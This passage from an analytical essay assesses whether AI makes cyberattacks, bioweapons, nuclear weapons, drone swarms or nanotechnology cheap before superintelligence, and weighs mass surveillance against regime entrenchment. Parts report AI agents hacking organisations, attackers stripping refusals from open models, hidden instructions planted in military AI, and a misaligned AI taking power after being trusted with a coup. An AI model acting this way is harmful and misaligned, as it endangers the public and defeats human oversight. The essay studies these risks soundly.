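The example assumes that AI speeds up every technology equally, but AI may help with one weapon long before it speeds up technology in general. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists narrow research tools among developments that might precede AGI and suggests they could accelerate progress in a single field. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, is an existing example. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, which by some measures would have taken researchers millions of years of work, but it has done nothing comparable for batteries or spacecraft.

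If a tool of this kind raised the pace to 20 for the weapon alone, the weapon would arrive after six months in both cases, half a year before superintelligence even in the fast takeoff. A fast takeoff therefore doesn't guarantee that superintelligence comes first. Exceptions are most likely where AI has plenty of data to learn from, people can test its suggestions quickly, and the weapon needs no rare materials or specialized facilities. General-purpose manufacturing could also produce exceptions. Kokotajlo notes that sufficiently advanced 3D printing could let almost anyone make terror weapons in secret, even if the printers' developers had no interest in weapons.

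The dates also indicate only when somebody could first use a technology, without identifying who. In the fast case, the owner of the superintelligence could decide not to develop the weapon, and the one-month gap would then matter little. But if thieves copied the model in its first week, they could develop the weapon themselves, provided they had enough chips to run the model and enough equipment to build what it designed.

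Open release of AI models matters more in the slow case. A government laboratory might be the first to get the weapon, in year 2, using AI that only a few companies could offer. If openly available models were four months behind the best closed ones, as Chan and colleagues' figure suggests, anyone could download equally capable AI before the end of that year. Any group with the materials and laboratory skill could then try to build the weapon during the eight years before superintelligence.

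## Which dangerous technologies are arriving before superintelligence?

Cyberattacks are the first dangerous technology that AI has clearly made easier. By December 2026, AI models were finding software flaws faster than people could fix them, and unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's encryption. AI also gives biologists expert advice and steers small groups of drones in war. It has done little so far to make nuclear weapons cheaper, and nobody has built anything close to molecular nanotechnology. These differences come mostly from what each technology requires besides knowledge.

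### Cyberattack

The main barrier to a serious cyberattack is expertise. An attacker has to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it and then work through the victim's network unnoticed. This takes no rare materials, and a computer can often check within seconds whether an attempt worked. *AI and cheap weapons* therefore predicts that hacking will be one of the first fields in which AI becomes superhuman. The essay argues for this without measuring anything, but events have mostly supported the prediction.

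In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, partly because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

Five months later, in April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had anything similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but that its practical advantage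 in finding them was unclear. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore had a head start of about two months.

Software companies and security researchers recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI. It also finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, which comes to roughly 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. Part of the increase is good news, because a recorded flaw is one that defenders know about. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year.

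Fixing software flaws has become the bottleneck. According to a November report in Infosecurity Magazine, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 AI-found flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they have to confirm each report, write a repair and make sure it doesn't break anything else. AI can help with all of this, but customers still have to install the repair. Until they do, publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is.

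Old systems that few people maintain are the most exposed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. Its November 2026 warning, *Cyber chief*, says "tech on the cheap" has left organisations open to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses. *AI and cheap weapons* likewise expects attackers to have the advantage against neglected systems that many people depend on, though it leaves open whether AI will benefit attackers or defenders more overall.

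Causing lasting physical damage is still harder than breaking into a network. The hackers who cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015 had spent months inside the electricity companies' networks learning how the controls worked. Engineers restored the supply within hours. AI would need some of the long-horizon ability described earlier to run such a campaign alone. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 showed that AI can already carry out a long series of steps without instructions, but skilled people with AI tools remain the more immediate threat.

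### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

Much of the internet's encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that somebody multiplied together. A big enough quantum computer could solve the most common of these problems. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore published its first post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Most organisations expected to have years to adopt them, because nobody had a suitable quantum computer.

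On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies did not consider this an immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a fuller account in a joint statement on 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so organisations have to replace the affected methods rather than patch a single program. The post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses.

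None of the official statements names an affected cryptographic method or gives the cost of an attack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not tell journalists whether it involved quantum computers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

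Outsiders filled the gap with guesses, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects them. The head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic and received a briefing, advised people to assume that the two main families of web encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, heard from a source that a widely used elliptic curve was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which can mean only that an attack takes less computation than it should. The NSA's guidance is weak evidence against the worst reading for RSA. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA suggests larger versions of established methods, including 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet switch. The NSA also doesn't say that any of the methods it tells operators to remove have been weakened.

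Some early reports confused the secret discoveries with papers that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Those papers concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards, and describe a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of outside cryptographers who had received the results two weeks earlier, found that the attack is far from breaking the current standards, because it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. However, the group expects others to improve the attack soon. It recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one method. AI may weaken the replacements too, so one migration might not be enough.

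Governments and companies responded within days, but their deadlines vary by years:

| Who | Deadline for post-quantum migration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | 2030 for exchanging keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
| UK organisations, highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |
| US federal agencies, all systems | 2035 |

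President Trump set the American deadlines in an executive order he signed in June 2026, before the warnings. On 3 December, NIST promised a faster timetable, while Britain kept its existing one. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Large online services can switch through automatic updates, and Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Some equipment is much harder to update, and the NSA warns owners may have to replace the hardware.

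Secrecy gives everyone else time to migrate to better encryption, but probably not much. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third developer with similar models might find them too. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, so a diplomatic message intercepted in 2026 stays at risk even if its sender switches in 2027.

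The American government has begun to control AI companies' research on cryptography. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) describes the companies as restricting access to cryptographic research. On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA had already shut down the AI companies' work on cryptography and had proposed security clearances and a first look at findings for any work that continued. Soghoian, who relays the report, considers such a ban unwise and unlikely to work. Researchers abroad would not have to obey it, and defenders could lose early warnings like this one.

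In this case a defence already existed, at least on paper, because NIST had published its new standards two years earlier. Cryptographers had prepared for quantum computers, and by luck the same preparation helped against an AI discovery. If a comparable weakness had appeared in a field without replacements ready, governments would have had no transition to speed up.

### Biological weapons

Making a biological weapon takes far less money than making a nuclear one, but it takes skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to use biological weapons and failed. The cult had ample funds and its own laboratories, and *AI and cheap weapons* attributes its failures to poor understanding. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on practised laboratory skill and good teamwork,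 which even large state programmes took years to develop. If she is right, AI advice lowers the barrier much less than it would if poor understanding were the main obstacle.

AI already does better than most expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) asks 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22%, with internet access and on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts. The test measures whether a model can diagnose a problem from a description or picture, which is useful in a laboratory but isn't the same as carrying out experiments.

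AI also helps people write better plans for acquiring biological weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft such a plan. Those who had only the internet scored about 25% on average, while those who could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards scored 63%. The groups were small, and nobody tried to carry out the plans. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to people with basic technical training, so it introduced stricter safeguards.

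*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested beginners on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with beginners using them, which suggests that the beginners did not make full use of the models. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

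The results look quite different for hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), from the research organisation Active Site, randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless laboratory tasks that use skills relevant to virology. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

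With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that it did about 1.4 times as well on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI might therefore have hindered the beginners slightly or helped them a great deal. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger. The trial is good evidence that expert-level answers did not turn beginners into competent virologists in 2025, but it is weaker evidence about what beginners could do with a current model, and no evidence about people who already have laboratory training.

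Trained biologists probably gain more from AI than novices do, because they can tell good advice from bad and carry it out. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had proposed changes that made a standard cloning procedure 79 times as efficient. Human scientists ran the experiments and gave the model the results. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. The model's developers had deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Both projects were benign and had expert staff, so they indicate what a well-run laboratory could do with AI, but not what a small group working in secret could do.

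*AI and cheap weapons* also discusses mirror life, hypothetical bacteria made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and natural predators might be unable to control them. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists urged researchers not to create such bacteria, even with built-in safety features. They thought the ability to make them was probably at least a decade away, because researchers would have to build an entire living cell from mirrored parts. AI could shorten that time, but there is no good measurement of how much.

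Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted before the evidence was conclusive. In July 2025, it applied its strictest biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. That May, the US government had ordered a pause in federal funding for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. These steps make misuse harder. The main remaining obstacles to turning AI advice into a working weapon are laboratory skill, equipment and materials, and no trial has yet measured how much the late-2026 models help people overcome them.

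### Nuclear weapons

Countries have found it much harder to obtain the material for a nuclear weapon than to design one. In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within about three years they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible. If knowledge were the main barrier, many countries could have had nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

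A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and separating it from the rest takes a specialised plant because the isotopes are chemically almost identical. Plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to process its used fuel. Such plants took most of the Manhattan Project's budget, and anyone who got the expertise for free would still have to pay for them.

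These plants also make a secret programme easier to discover and stop. Satellites can photograph them, inspectors can take samples, and suppliers can report unusual orders. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites.

Running enrichment plants still takes expertise. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it had made little progress towards a weapon when it gave up the programme in December 2003. It had too few skilled engineers, a shortage that an AI adviser might have eased. AI could therefore shorten the programme of a state that can afford enrichment, while doing much less for a terrorist group that cannot.

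New uranium enrichment technology could change this more than AI advice does. The first American enrichment plants were among the largest buildings in the world, and modern centrifuges do the same work in much less space with far less electricity. Lasers might reduce both further. Global Laser Enrichment, a company that wants to make reactor fuel, completed a large-scale demonstration in North Carolina in October 2025. In 2010, the American Physical Society asked the US nuclear regulator to assess the proliferation risk of laser enrichment plants before licensing them, because they could be smaller and harder to detect. The regulator turned down the request.

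Laser enrichment has been in development for decades, which suggests it is difficult even for companies with government support. AI could help design better lasers or simulate the process, but engineers would still need uranium and would have to build and test the equipment. There is little public evidence that AI has lowered the cost of enrichment. It could do so indirectly, because AI companies want more electricity and some of the new reactors they may buy use more highly enriched fuel than existing ones. In *Science* in 2024, R. Scott Kemp and colleagues argued that governments had underestimated the weapons potential of that fuel.

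Cheap nuclear weapons are therefore unlikely to arrive before superintelligence if takeoff is fast. If takeoff lasts decades, the forecast depends on advances in enrichment that nobody can predict well. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, ordinary people could make nuclear weapons from common materials. AI developments so far have not brought the real world much closer to that.

### Drone swarms

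Drones are already cheap, but they have been hard to use in large numbers, mainly because each one needs a pilot and a radio link that defenders can jam. Software that recognises a target and steers the last part of the flight removes the vulnerability to jamming, and software that coordinates several drones lets one person control them all. *AI and cheap weapons* predicts that both changes will favour attackers. It cites Russian attacks in which only about a fifth of the drones got through but still disabled a third of Ukraine's electrical grid in a week.

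The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used the company Swarmer's software to coordinate drones in more than 100 operations. They usually sent three drones at a time and sometimes as many as eight, far fewer than the thousands that writers on AI risk describe. An army that wanted a swarm that large would need enough factories, batteries and explosives, as well as software that still worked when the enemy changed tactics.

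Very small drones are also limited by energy. *AI and cheap weapons* argues that drones as small as bumblebees must be possible because bumblebees exist. Bumblebees show that physics allows such drones, but not when engineers could build them. The Black Hornet, a reconnaissance helicopter that several armies use, weighs tens of grams and can fly for about half an hour. Flying robots the size of insects have mostly depended on a wire for power. Drones that small would also be useful for surveillance, which would require the same advances in batteries and motors.

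### Molecular nanotechnology

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, worked out the most detailed proposal for molecular nanotechnology in *Nanosystems* (1992). In his design, tiny machines pass reactive molecules along a production line and press them onto a growing part, and larger machines assemble the parts. Such a factory could in principle make very strong materials, fast computers and weapons cheaply and in large quantities.

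Scientists have demonstrated parts of what Drexler proposed. In 1989, physicists at IBM used a microscope tip to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a very cold metal surface. In 2003, a Japanese team removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put them back using only mechanical force, which is closer to what Drexler had in mind. Living cells are stronger evidence that molecular machines can make things, because they build proteins from genetic instructions. But cells work in water and use much softer materials than Drexler's diamond-like parts.

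A gram of carbon contains about 50 billion trillion atoms, so a microscope placing one atom a second would need about 1.6 quadrillion years to assemble it. Even if each tool placed a million atoms a second, making a gram in a day would take nearly 600 billion tools working at once. People could not make that many tools one at a time, so early machines would have to help build later ones. Drexler's proposal therefore still needs a set of reliable reactions, tools that can perform them repeatedly, and a practical route from the first crude machine to a factory.

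Researchers also disagree about whether the full proposal can work. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected that mechanical "fingers" would be too thick to handle individual atoms and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied in their 2003 debate that the design does not use such fingers, and compared its tools to enzymes, which bring molecules together in the right positions. A US National Research Council committee concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems could do.

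AI has helped most with protein design, an earlier step toward a molecular factory. In 1981, Drexler suggested designing proteins as the first molecular machines. AI can now propose new proteins with a chosen shape, and some of them work when scientists make them. In 2020, Leinen and colleagues also trained an AI program to control a microscope and detach single molecules from a silver surface, which is difficult for people because they cannot see exactly what is happening. But detaching a molecule is much easier than building a machine, and neither advance has produced anything like a molecular factory.

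MacAskill and Moorhouse place molecular nanotechnology late in the technology explosion they describe, which fits their view that physical technology will lag behind computer work. Yudkowsky also expects nanotechnology only after superintelligence, but he expects it to arrive abruptly.

### Which technologies are nearest?

The table gives rough judgements for two dates, one near the AI Futures Project's forecasts and one that allows for a long takeoff.

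| Technology | Position in December 2026 | Before superintelligence in 2028? | Before superintelligence in 2045? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided cyberattack | In use | Yes | Yes | High |
| Small groups of AI-guided drones | In use by armies | Yes | Yes | High |
| Biological weapons by trained people with AI help | AI gives expert-level advice | Probably | Very probably | Moderate |
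| Biological weapons by beginners with AI help | No clear benefit in the 2025 laboratory trial | Doubtful | Probably | Low |
| Cheap swarms of thousands of drones | Small groups only | Doubtful | Probably | Moderate |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody can make them | Very unlikely | Possible | Low |
| Nuclear weapons without large plants | No public sign of a practical method | Very unlikely | Doubtful | Moderate |
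| Molecular nanotechnology | Isolated demonstrations | Very unlikely | Doubtful | Moderate |

A biological weapon could do far more harm than the cyberattacks seen so far, so it deserves more attention than its third place suggests. The evidence about biological weapons is also less complete than the evidence about software, because researchers cannot ethically test the most dangerous parts, and an attack would provide better evidence only after it was too late to prevent it.

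### Cheaper and more open models

AI that only a few companies can offer today will be available to many more people within months or years. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate applied to hacking, a campaign that needed $1 million of AI computing in 2026 would cost about $77,000 in 2027 and less than $6,000 in 2028. Defenders benefit from the same fall in price, but they have to check every system they own, while an attacker may need to find only one they missed.

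Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also remove the developer's control. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, monitor accounts or send difficult questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5. Someone running a downloaded model can switch off outside filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, which put them roughly where the best closed models had been in March or April, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. On those figures, holding back a model delays the spread of its hacking ability by about half a year.

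Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's ability by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA accused companies based in China of doing this to American AI companies on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). Securing a model's files does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only its answers.

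Such models give an attacker almost everything needed for hacking. The attacker also needs a computer and a target, but both are easy to find. Governments recognised the danger before the cryptography warnings. The NSA and its partner agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint call to action on AI and cybersecurity on 22 June (NSA, 2026).

Biological advice spreads just as easily, but using it requires a laboratory. A downloaded model could help a trained biologist without any company noticing, while a beginner would still have to learn to do the experiments. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the designers of the bacterial viruses did. For open models, this works better than teaching them to refuse, but it becomes less effective if someone else adds the missing data later.

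Drone software is easy to copy and the parts are already on sale, so small groups of drones could spread quickly beyond armies. Large swarms would spread more slowly because they require more machines. Open models help least with nuclear weapons, since they provide neither uranium nor an enrichment plant. No usable molecular nanotechnology exists yet to spread. If superintelligence eventually worked out how to build the first molecular factory, however, the design could be copied like any other file, and whoever had it would need only the equipment to make the first machine.

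## What follows if cheap weapons or mass surveillance arrive first?

If cheap weapons arrive before governments can watch for them, a few people could do harm on a scale that only states can today. If mass surveillance arrives first, governments might be able to stop those people, but could also use the same cameras and software to stay in power. By December 2026, surveillance had spread further than most cheap weapons, although police were not using it in ways that would stop someone from building such a weapon.

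### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument for surveillance as a protection against cheap weapons. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

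Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines a less lucky history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But he could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and others would eventually have found the method anyway. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would then destroy many cities. The survivors live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance in Bostrom's optimistic version, while in his pessimistic one they fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb.

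Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make it extremely likely that civilisation will be devastated, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

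A weapon that is harder to make than the glass-and-metal bomb can still be a black ball if it does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, a single success would be enough to devastate civilization.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million of the world's 8 billion people is 8,000. Police who stopped 99% of them would miss 80, each of whom might destroy a city. In the case of the pathogen, even police who stopped 99.9% would miss eight, which is still too many.

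Ordinary policing relies heavily on deterrence, which doesn't stop people who don't care what happens to them. Bostrom therefore argues that states would have to watch people closely enough to intervene before an attack. In the "High-tech Panopticon", his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and passes suspicious ones to officers, who can send police or a drone. If this cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output.

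Policing individuals would not be enough if states themselves were the danger. For example, if new technology rewarded whichever side attacked first, a government that watched all its citizens could still start a war. A single country that refused to police its citizens could also put everyone else at risk from an engineered pathogen. Bostrom concludes that the world would need global governance strong enough to bind states in these cases.

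Bostrom argues that the hypothesis provides one substantial reason for stronger policing and global governance, but he accepts that other reasons might outweigh it and does not recommend the Panopticon outright. He considers the hypothesis an open question, and he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance because he thinks people already know them. However, he doubts that governments could safely wait for proof, because a surveillance system takes years to build and a dangerous recipe could spread online within hours. They could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but this would create what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism", since any later government could switch it on.

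### Objections to the urn and to concentrated power

The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that inventions are not random draws from an urn. Engineers develop each technology from existing ones in many small steps, so researchers could map which technologies lead to which and find the black balls before anyone draws them. Governments could then steer research away from them, which might make mass surveillance unnecessary.

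Bostrom accepts part of this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that strings might connect some of them. But a map of dangerous technologies would also show attackers where to look. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) observes that knowing a dangerous technology is possible can be almost enough to bring it about. He thinks early warnings about AI inspired some founders of the leading AI companies.

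A map could also miss the worst dangers. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, which puts out ordinary fires, and magnesium sand, which can burn in carbon dioxide. The inhabitants would never see a fire until their chemists learned enough to light one, and it might then spread across the planet. Nielsen has not checked the chemistry in detail, but the example shows how a civilisation could exist for thousands of years without suspecting that a black ball was possible.

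Other critics argue that surveillance is not the only protection, since good vaccines and masks might defeat an engineered virus without anyone watching the person who made it. Bostrom's defenders reply that a virus these measures could defeat would not be a black ball. That is true by definition, but it means the argument for surveillance applies only to technologies that nothing else could stop, and nobody has shown that any exist.

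A government powerful enough to prevent a disaster might also use that power for other purposes. Many governments keep farm subsidies that economists consider wasteful, because small, well-organised groups benefit from them. A government could similarly use surveillance to watch its opponents instead of laboratories. Bostrom himself warns that a bad world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

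Ćirković adds that oppression may create the people surveillance is supposed to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence for this, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult recruited its members in a democracy.

Bostrom's own reasoning suggests that the number of would-be attackers matters less than one might expect. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Doubling the number of would-be attackers then raises the probability of devastation by only about six percentage points, and halving it lowers the probability equally. Even if Ćirković is right about oppression, its effect on the number of attackers may therefore be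 a small part of the case against surveillance, the larger part being what governments would do with the power.

### AI surveillance in 2026

In November 2026, Hong Kong's police announced that they would add AI facial recognition to the city's camera network and aim for 60,000 cameras by 2028. Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), an issue of a daily surveillance news digest, reports that an inspector must approve each search and that the police can keep data for up to 180 days. They also plan to connect cameras in shopping malls. In India, police in Andhra Pradesh opened a command centre that combines facial recognition with drones, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026).

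British police use live facial recognition, which compares every passing face with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street from December (Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026)). Results elsewhere have been modest. Norwich police scanned more than 7,000 people without a match. Suffolk police scanned 80,000 faces in August and made four arrests (Crow's Nest's *Suffolk Constabulary will deploy live…* (2026)). A facial recognition van in Southampton also led to four arrests, for alleged offences that included fraud (Crow's Nest's *Southampton police deploy facial recognition* (2026)).

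The most contested network in the United States belongs to Flock Safety, whose cameras read licence plates. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026) argues that it has grown into a system that can track dissenters. Regulation was already behind when *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (Lartey, 2025) described how AI was changing police work, and it was still behind a year later, according to *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026). Individual officers have abused the data too. In late November, Crow's Nest listed four police departments whose officers faced investigation, charges or arrest for misusing plate-reader records.

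American towns have also shown that people can still get surveillance removed. At least ten local governments moved to restrict or drop Flock's cameras between the summer and early November. Lowell, Arkansas, passed an ordinance requiring their removal, and police in Plymouth unplugged theirs after the council voted to end the contract, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026). These decisions were possible because residents could complain in public and vote. But an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County told police to monitor people who opposed the cameras.

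Most of these systems look for people or vehicles that the police already want to find. A biologist with no criminal record who worked on a pathogen in private would not be on a watchlist. To catch that person, the police would have to monitor behaviour, which produces many more false alarms. Suppose 100 people in a country of 100 million are preparing an attack, and a system catches 99 of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. The police would have to investigate about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every plotter caught. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require a system that wrongly flags only about one innocent person in 10,000.

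Narrower monitoring would avoid much of this problem for biological weapons. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, tracking key materials, and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order so that people don't need their own machines. These measures would affect thousands of people instead of billions, but they would do little against a weapon that anyone could make from household materials.

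Surveillance could advance quickly even in a fast takeoff. Hong Kong is adding software to its existing camera network, and phones put microphones and cameras almost everywhere. Better AI could make this equipment far more useful without requiring the materials, laboratories or machines that many weapons still need.

### How surveillance could keep a regime in power

Surveillance that can find a bioterrorist can also find a strike organiser. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes this point about both surveillance and AI lie detection, which could expose coup plotters as well as people who dislike the government. Governments already use surveillance technology on crowds. French police have searched footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters, and India's Supreme Court has taken up a challenge to facial recognition at protests.

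China provides the best evidence that surveillance protects a government. In 2019, Human Rights Watch analysed a police app from Xinjiang that told officers to investigate people for reasons such as unusually high electricity use. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The paper's data cover local protests, so they do not show whether the technology could save a national government in a crisis.

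Surveillance alone could not save the East German regime. In 1989 the Stasi, its secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people, along with a large network of informants. On 9 October, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway. Thousands of armed police and soldiers were waiting but did not attack, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The state knew a great deal about its opponents but still depended on people to use force against them.

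A loyal automated army and bureaucracy would remove most of that dependence. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such a regime could outlast its founder. Human successors usually have ideas of their own, but people can copy an AI's values exactly. Foreign rivals might still defeat the regime, unless it controlled the whole world.

Much of this needs only intermediate AI. Guarding a building, recognising a face and following an order are far easier than running a two-year research project, though replacing an entire civil service would take something close to AGI. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of them acted slowly or reluctantly, and lawmakers got inside and voted against the declaration within three hours. Armed drones ordered to keep everyone out might have carried out the order without delay.

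Someone other than a president could also seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that staff at the companies that build military AI could insert hidden instructions, or that hackers could take control of it. Governments and AI companies are already arguing about who sets the limits on military AI. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a dispute in which the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and a federal court granted the company a preliminary injunction. The dispute includes whether the military may use language models in lethal autonomous weapons and how it may use AI to process intelligence. The limits will depend partly on a private firm if Anthropic wins, but mostly on the government's reading of the law if it loses.

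An AI-assisted coup could also end in a takeover by the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with the job and could not easily have people check its work. A misaligned system would then be in a good position to take power.

### Surveillance with provable limits

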